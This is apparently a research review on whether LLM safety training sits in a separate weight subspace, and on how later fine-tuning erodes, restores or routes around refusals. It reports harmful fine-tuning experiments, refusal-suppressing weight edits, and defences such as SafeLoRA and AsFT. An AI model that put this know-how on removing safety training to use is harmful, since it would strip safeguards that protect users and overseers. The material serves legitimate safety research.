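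Several methods for protecting safety during later fine-tuning assume that safety occupies a separate part of weight space. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one of them, SafeLoRA, which treats the weight difference between a chat model and its base model as a "safety subspace". SafeLoRA projects later LoRA changes onto this subspace if they depart from it too much.

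In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They derived one candidate for the safety subspace from the weight difference between the base model and the developer's chat model, and another from their own safety training, which fine-tuned the base model on safe answers only.

For each matrix in the weight difference, they took the k strongest singular directions on the output side and stored them as the columns of a matrix U. They then fine-tuned the chat or safety-trained model on new data and split the resulting weight change, Δ, into two parts:

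inside the subspace = UUᵀΔ, and outside the subspace = Δ − UUᵀΔ

An experimenter can add back either part alone and test the model. The subspaces were large. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest setting, 1 per cent, gives 40 directions, and 25 per cent gives 1,024. Ponkshe and colleagues also built two kinds of control subspace of the same size, one from randomly chosen singular directions of the same weight difference and one from a random matrix.

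In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on mathematics problems and another on harmful answers, then kept only the part of the change inside a subspace. They measured accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini score answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives results for the chat models when the subspace contained a quarter of the directions, alongside the random-matrix control.

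| Model | Maths accuracy, no change / whole change (%) | Maths accuracy, random / top quarter (%) | Harm score, no change / whole change | Harm score, random / top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 / 36 | 17 / 21 | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.05 / 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 / 61 | 50 / 53 | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.65 / 1.80 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 / 72 | 63 / 64 | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.50 / 1.71 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 / 30 | 23 / 24 | 1.74 / 3.41 | 1.91 / 2.34 |
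| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 / 81 | 75 / 74 | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.40 / 1.56 |

The top subspace held about the same share of each change's squared length as a random subspace did, whether the training was harmful or useful. Harmful training therefore doesn't concentrate in the directions that the developer's training had changed most. But the part inside the top subspace usually had more effect on both mathematics and harmfulness than an equally large part inside a random one. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general, not just safety.

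This fits the two smallest models well. In the larger ones, the top directions matter more clearly for harmfulness than for mathematics. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter reproduced 36 per cent of the rise in the harm score, and the random quarter 10 per cent. For mathematics, the shares were 40 and 30 per cent. The mathematics gains in these models are small, so a difference of one percentage point may be noise, but the results don't show that the directions amplify both kinds of behaviour equally.

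In the second experiment, the researchers trained the models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful examples, then tried to remove the harm by discarding the part of the change inside the supposed safety subspace. This worked less well than discarding a random part of the same size, because harmfulness fell about as fast but mathematical ability fell faster.

### What subspace overlap can miss

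The third experiment looked elsewhere for a safety subspace, comparing the main directions of several weight changes. For each change, the researchers kept just enough singular directions to hold a chosen share of its squared length. They then measured overlap as in the comparisons of misaligned models, dividing by the smaller number of directions when two subspaces differed in size. The average overlap between random subspaces is the larger number of directions divided by the number of dimensions in the full space.

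Every pair of weight changes overlapped more than expected by chance, but in the chat models the change from harmful training overlapped most with the change from mathematics training. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should overlap strongly with the developer's safety training, because it destroys the safety which that training built. In the models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, the strongest overlap was between safety training and mathematics training. The results were similar in a Llama model that they had safety-trained with DPO.

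In the chat models, part of this pattern may come from the training set-up. The researchers made the harmful and mathematics changes themselves, from the same starting model with the same settings, while the developer's training was longer and taught many other things. The researchers' own safety training avoided this problem but was weak, lowering Llama-2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the developer's chat model.

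The measure could also miss a single important direction. Suppose two weight changes each need 100 directions among 4,096 and share only one. That direction adds 0.01 to the overlap, less than the 0.024 expected by chance for subspaces of this size. The experiment is good evidence against a large, separate safety subspace, but a small one could exist without noticeably raising the overlap.

The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations on mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. But two groups of activations can span the same directions and still be easy to separate. If activations on harmless prompts lie near (10, 1) and those on harmful prompts near (10, −1), with some variation in both entries, each group spans the whole plane and their overlap is 1, but the sign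 of the second entry separates them perfectly. The result is therefore compatible with the clear harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal within a model. They object to the stronger claim that these directions form a stable subspace that contains only safety.

### The claim of a narrow safe region

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They take the weight difference between a chat model and its base model as the "alignment direction". They claim that a model can stay safe when its weights move far along this direction, but soon becomes unsafe when they move perpendicular to it. They call the safe region a "narrow safety basin". Their method, also called AsFT, penalises the perpendicular part of the weight change during fine-tuning.

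AsFT worked well as a defence when Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to classify news articles on data containing between 0 and 20 per cent harmful examples. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5 per cent of malicious requests after ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT reduced this to 4.1 per cent with no loss of accuracy, while SafeLoRA reduced it to 6.8 per cent but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

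The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights of three models before safety failed. They could move them 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from training on harmful answers. But moving along the harmful direction should make a model unsafe quickly, whatever its angle to the alignment direction. Moving far enough back along the alignment direction also leads to the base model, so the safe range has to end somewhere.

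Yang and colleagues also found that harmful training was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. This is weak evidence about harm, because almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their random directions had a cosine of only 0.0085 with the alignment direction. Peng and colleagues, whose work AsFT builds on, had found that models stay safe after moderate moves in random directions, so moving at right angles to the alignment direction can't be what makes a model unsafe. Yang and colleagues mention directions from harmless training but give no cosines for them.

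A simpler explanation is that AsFT keeps the weights close to their starting point. If the alignment direction is one long vector, a cosine of 0.0006 means that less than a millionth of the harmful change's squared length lies along it. Penalising everything else is then almost the same as penalising the whole change, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did to keep models close to their linearised versions. This would also explain why penalising only the part along the alignment direction didn't reduce harm, since that penalty left nearly all of the change unconstrained. A fair test would compare AsFT with an ordinary distance penalty and with a penalty on movement perpendicular to a random direction.

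### How the results fit together

Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful training has a strong effect inside the alignment subspace, while Yang and colleagues found that movement along the alignment direction is mostly safe. Both can be true because a subspace of output directions contains many different weight changes. Suppose alignment changed a 2-by-2 matrix by rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and later training changes it by rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The later change lies entirely inside the alignment subspace because both changes affect only the first output. But they depend on different inputs, and are perpendicular as vectors of four weights. A later change can therefore stay within the subspace and be unrelated to alignment, or opposed to it.

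Some newer defences define safety by inputs instead. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts each change to a weight matrix so that the matrix's outputs on a sample of harmful prompts stay almost the same. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a similar restriction. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test this approach, because they derived their subspaces from weight differences. However, the restriction covers only harmful prompts that resemble the sample.

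The training method may also affect how separate safety training is from the rest of the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of safety training with those of the model's existing weights. The similarity was usually below 0.1 when the safety training used LoRA and above 0.4 when it changed all the weights. Developers might therefore be able to deliberately keep safety training fairly separate, but that would also make the safety training easier to remove.

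The results on activations and weights measure different things. Changing activations along one direction can be enough to switch off refusal because refusal depends on that direction. The direction needn't contain everything the model learned in safety training, and recognition of harm seems to lie mostly outside it. It also needn't be specific to safety, since refusals for lack of knowledge share much of it. Switching off refusal may therefore leave most of the weight changes from safety training in place, which could affect how easily further training restores refusal.

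OLMo's published checkpoints would allow a more direct measurement. Someone could run the same harmful and harmless prompts through the model before and after SFT, and calculate how much of each activation shift lies along the refusal direction. If the share were large on harmful prompts and small on harmless ones, that would suggest the direction captures much of what SFT taught the model about refusal. If it were small on both, the direction would control refusal but account for only a small part of what SFT changed.

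## What further training undoes

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, an unintended reversal of behaviour. Researchers disagree about the cause and about whether the weights return to their earlier values or move somewhere new.

### Resistance and rebound

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in data compression. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The training loss therefore measures the length of the compressed text.

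Suppose a model of limited size compresses three datasets at once: a large one for pre-training, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues prove that as the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pre-training data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

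The proof relies on a simplified compression scheme and an assumed distribution of answers. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and usually leaves out the older data. The theorem covers only the model's outputs, so it doesn't predict how the weights change during training.

Ji and colleagues call a model's tendency to keep its pre-trained behaviour "resistance". To test for it, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss may also mean that the earlier checkpoint's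 answers were more predictable, rather than that the model returned to them more easily.

"Rebound" is a fine-tuned model's quick return towards its pre-trained behaviour when it is trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on a larger number of safe answers started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline was steep at first, then slowed. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training.

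A model that starts out safer has more safety to lose, which explains part of the faster decline but not why the model ended up less safe. Ji and colleagues attribute the slowdown to resistance as the model nears its pre-trained behaviour, but safety would also level off once the model had learned the unsafe data.

### Relearning after a reversal

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the change in behaviour from single training steps. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, each answer is one token and training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others. One step of SFT with learning rate η then changes S by

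ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) × [(a − b) · q − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

Here q is the distribution of answers in the training data, a is the model's distribution over its aligned answers, and b is its distribution over the rest. Huang and colleagues call the term with q the driving force and the other two terms the rebound force. The sum Σaᵢ² is 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer, and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. If S is 0.9 and the non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, the rebound force is −0.89 with a single aligned answer and −0.08 with ten, so refusals that vary little should be easier to lose. Labunets had found that such refusals are also easier to remove by suppressing one direction.

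Despite its name, the rebound force depends only on the model's current answers, not directly on its pre-training. If the training data matched those answers exactly, the two forces would cancel. S falls when the new data gives the aligned answers too little support. The general version of the theory also assumes that the pattern of interactions between examples stays fairly stable during training, a condition close to the lazy regime.

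The experiments used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after brief training to follow instructions. In the forward stage, Huang and colleagues trained a model towards some behaviour, such as giving safe answers. In the reverse stage, they trained it on opposite data. Safety quickly fell back to about its original level, however long the forward stage had lasted. Models with emergent misalignment returned to normal just as readily after a few steps on benign data, so safe behaviour isn't uniquely fragile. (Qwen's base version already had some safety training, so the researchers left it out of the safety tests.)

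They also varied the wording of the safe answers, from one fixed template to many styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on more uniform answers lost their safety faster, as the theory predicts. This happened whether the further training used ordinary instruction data or unsafe answers.

Huang and colleagues added a third stage, re-alignment, which Ji and colleagues had not tested. From each reverse run, Huang's team took the checkpoint whose score was closest to the score before forward training, then repeated the forward training. The longer the original forward stage had been, the faster the model relearned. They found this "rehearsal priming" in safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment. If the reverse stage had restored the old weights, the length of the original forward stage couldn't have mattered, so models with nearly the same score must have had different weights.

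This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that a behaviour can disappear long before the internal representations behind it. It also means that a model that no longer seems emergently misaligned may become misaligned again after very little harmful training. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces, because doing so would take too much computation for models of this size, so the cause of the faster relearning is less certain than the effect.

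### A direction back towards earlier training

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) think that large early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour and that later safety training moves the model only a short way from it. They use the training history to define a reversion direction in the activations, which points back towards the earlier behaviour. They then measure how closely the activation shift from later fine-tuning follows this direction.

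In their main experiments, the cosine similarity between the shift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, when about 42 per cent of the shift's squared length lay along that direction. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. But that baseline is lenient, because even unrelated training runs from one model can produce similar activation shifts. A direction between two other checkpoints would be a stricter comparison. Still, Drake and Eberstadt had also seen fine-tuning on code move a Qwen model's activations back towards the base model.

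Poppi and Lukas also provide stronger evidence from an intervention. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, the cosine at step 100 fell from 0.65 to −0.21, and harmfulness fell from 19.0 to 8.5 per cent, with little loss of performance on the new task. The negative cosine means that the activations ended up slightly further from the earlier behaviour than they started, so some of the benefit may come from pushing the model away from that behaviour as well as from preventing its return. They don't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

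### Paths that bend towards sensitive weights

Training a model on school mathematics can damage its safety. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, because updates for an unrelated task should almost miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the updates do miss those directions at first, but that curvature then bends the training path towards them.

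A model with two weights, w and s, shows how this can happen. Suppose safety depends only on s, the new task has the loss −w − ws, and both weights start at 0. The slope with respect to s is −w, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only w. As w grows, the slope gets steeper and gradient descent begins to move s. After a short time t, w is about t and s is about t²/2. If the harm is proportional to s², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

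Springer and colleagues define a language model's sensitive directions as those along which a small weight change most alters the probabilities of safe answers. They prove that early in training, harm grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if three conditions hold: a few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity, the first updates barely move the weights along those directions, and curvature turns later updates towards them.

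The argument depends most on that last condition, which Springer and colleagues did not measure because doing so would take too much compute. The growth law also holds only for an initial period of unknown length. The theorem therefore describes one way harmless training could damage safety. Springer and colleagues suggest that this damage is inevitable, but the theorem supports that conclusion only if a real model meets the conditions.

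The researchers fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and had another language model score the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the results.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA / full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 1.77 |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.63 / 3.42 | 1.10 / 1.38 |
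| Bad medical advice | 3.92 / 3.86 | 2.46 / 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 / 3.98 | 4.89 / 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LoRA training on summaries or on 100 mathematics examples left Llama's harmfulness score essentially unchanged. The same mathematics examples seriously damaged Qwen.

They also computed an overlap score, which measures how much of each total weight change lies along the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the more harmful datasets mostly had higher scores, but after LoRA there was no clear relation between harmfulness and score. The score rises with the square of the length of the weight change, so a dataset may score highly just because it moves the weights further. The score also compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show that the path between them bent.

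In their work on safety subspaces, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. This is compatible with the theorem, which requires the sensitive directions to be few but doesn't require them to affect only safety. However, if useful answers are equally sensitive to movement along these directions, curvature can't explain why safety declines while other skills remain.

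Poppi and Lukas find the harmful movement from the first update, and it points back to an earlier state of the model. In Springer and colleagues' curvature account, this movement is almost absent at first, and moving either way along a sensitive direction does damage, so the model need not return to an earlier state. Poppi and Lukas had some success over 100 steps by blocking one direction, but Springer and colleagues argue that a fixed block protects the model only temporarily, because the sensitive directions turn as the weights change.

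Both accounts could still be right, since one concerns activations and the other weights. Activations can start to shift along the reversion direction well before the model's answers change much. Settling the question would require tracking changes in both activations and weights during the same training run.

Another explanation, from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), is that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that routes it towards refusal. If the rest of what the model learned in safety training stays intact, this would explain why safety is both easy to lose and easy to restore.

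### A weight edit that outlasts its effect

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in five chat models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, by making a small linear change to their weights. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data to study the return of refusals. Because they knew exactly what the edit had changed, they could measure how much of the edit training undid.

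For SFT they used about 262,000 general instructions with answers. They estimate that roughly 0.1 per cent of the answers in this collection are refusals, which would be around 260 examples. For reinforcement learning they used prompts from a human-preference dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. They measured the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, R, and defined

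preservation = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited)

A preservation of 1 means that the edit kept its whole effect, and 0 means that refusals returned to their original level.

| Model | Original refusals (%) | After edit (%) | After edit and SFT (%) | After edit and reinforcement learning (%) | Preservation, SFT / reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 0.38 / 1.00 |
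| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 0.56 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 0.15 / 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | −0.04 / 0.89 |

On average, the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect after SFT and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of the two methods, because the data and settings differed. SFT ran for more than twice as many steps, at ten times the learning rate, and trained the models directly on written refusals.

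Some of the edit's effect survived SFT in SOLAR. After SFT, the edited model still refused 17 percentage points less often than the unedited one. The edit seems completely lost if we overlook that SFT also raised the unedited model's refusals, from 60 to 79 per cent.

To measure recovery in the weights, Glass and colleagues used the ratio

ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

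where d is the direction that the edit targets, and dᵀW lists how strongly each input to a weight matrix W moves its output along d. The ratio is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the matrix has regained its old strength along d. The average was 0.4 per cent over all 20 runs, which included a second edit that shortened answers. For the refusal edit after SFT, where most of the behaviour had come back, it was still only 1.0 per cent. No run reached 2 per cent, and there was no significant correlation between recovery in the weights and recovery in behaviour.

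These low ratios are less surprising given how little fine-tuning changed the weights. Along an average random direction, it changed the matrices by about 0.55 per cent of their original strength. Undoing the whole edit would have required a change about 180 times as large along one direction. It is more surprising that such small changes brought back so many refusals.

Training changed the weights along the edited direction nearly three times as much as along a random one, but it didn't rebuild the old pattern. For example, suppose a matrix originally moved its output along d with strengths of 10 and 0 for two inputs, and the edit set both to zero. If training then produces strengths of 0 and 0.2, the output moves along d again, but only for the second input. The ratio ρ is 2 per cent, although none of the old pattern has returned.

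In the six runs that allowed a direct comparison, the new and old patterns had an average cosine of only 0.07. A stricter measure counts only movement directly opposite to the edit. By that measure, training reversed 0.09 per cent of the edit on average and 0.79 per cent at most. Kodama and colleagues, by contrast, had found that recovery ran almost parallel to the original change in very small networks trained on logical formulas.

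Glass and colleagues conclude that training works around the edit, but haven't identified how. They measured only matrices that contained the edit, so refusals may have returned through other weights, through the small new pattern along d, or both. Applying the edit again after fine-tuning would help separate these possibilities. If refusals persisted, they would no longer depend on the old direction.

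The refusals in the SFT data, though only 0.1 per cent of it, probably helped to bring the behaviour back. The same data contained little that directly opposed short answers, and the brevity edit kept 73 per cent of its effect on average after SFT. But SOLAR lost the brevity edit completely too, and Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of refusals, so how much the refusals contributed is unknown. Their result is evidence against the idea that further training always pulls models back towards pre-training. Base models refuse less reliably than chat models, so such a pull should have kept refusals low, but they rose.

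### Factual edits that fade

Edits to a model's factual knowledge often fade with later training, even when that training is unrelated. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) changed models' answers to factual questions, for example making English rather than French the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions or on questions that require combining several facts. They tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and training method.

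On one benchmark, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of edits by an average of 16 per cent in GPT-J, 40 per cent in Llama-2 7B and 41 per cent in GPT2-XL. The drop varied widely between training methods. Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 74 per cent in Llama-2, well above that model's average, but by less than 5 per cent in GPT-J, well below its average.

When an edit faded during fine-tuning, the old answer didn't always come back. One edit changed the place where Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations further than editing had, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's shift rather than back along it. Refusal may return more cleanly because the rest of a chat model still supports it, whereas a newly inserted fact has little support elsewhere in the model.

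In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-2 and then fine-tuned only the layers that the edits had not touched. Before this training, the new answer was more probable than the old one for every edited fact, but afterwards this was true for only 60 per cent. They also report that training all the layers erased far fewer edits, but this comparison is doubtful because their main results for Llama-2 show much larger losses after such training.

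In this experiment, the old answers regained their lead even though the edited weights had not changed. Merging a fine-tuned model with its predecessor does move the weights back, but behaviour can also return in other ways. An edit that is intact in a model's weights may therefore no longer work, and Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after every further round of training.
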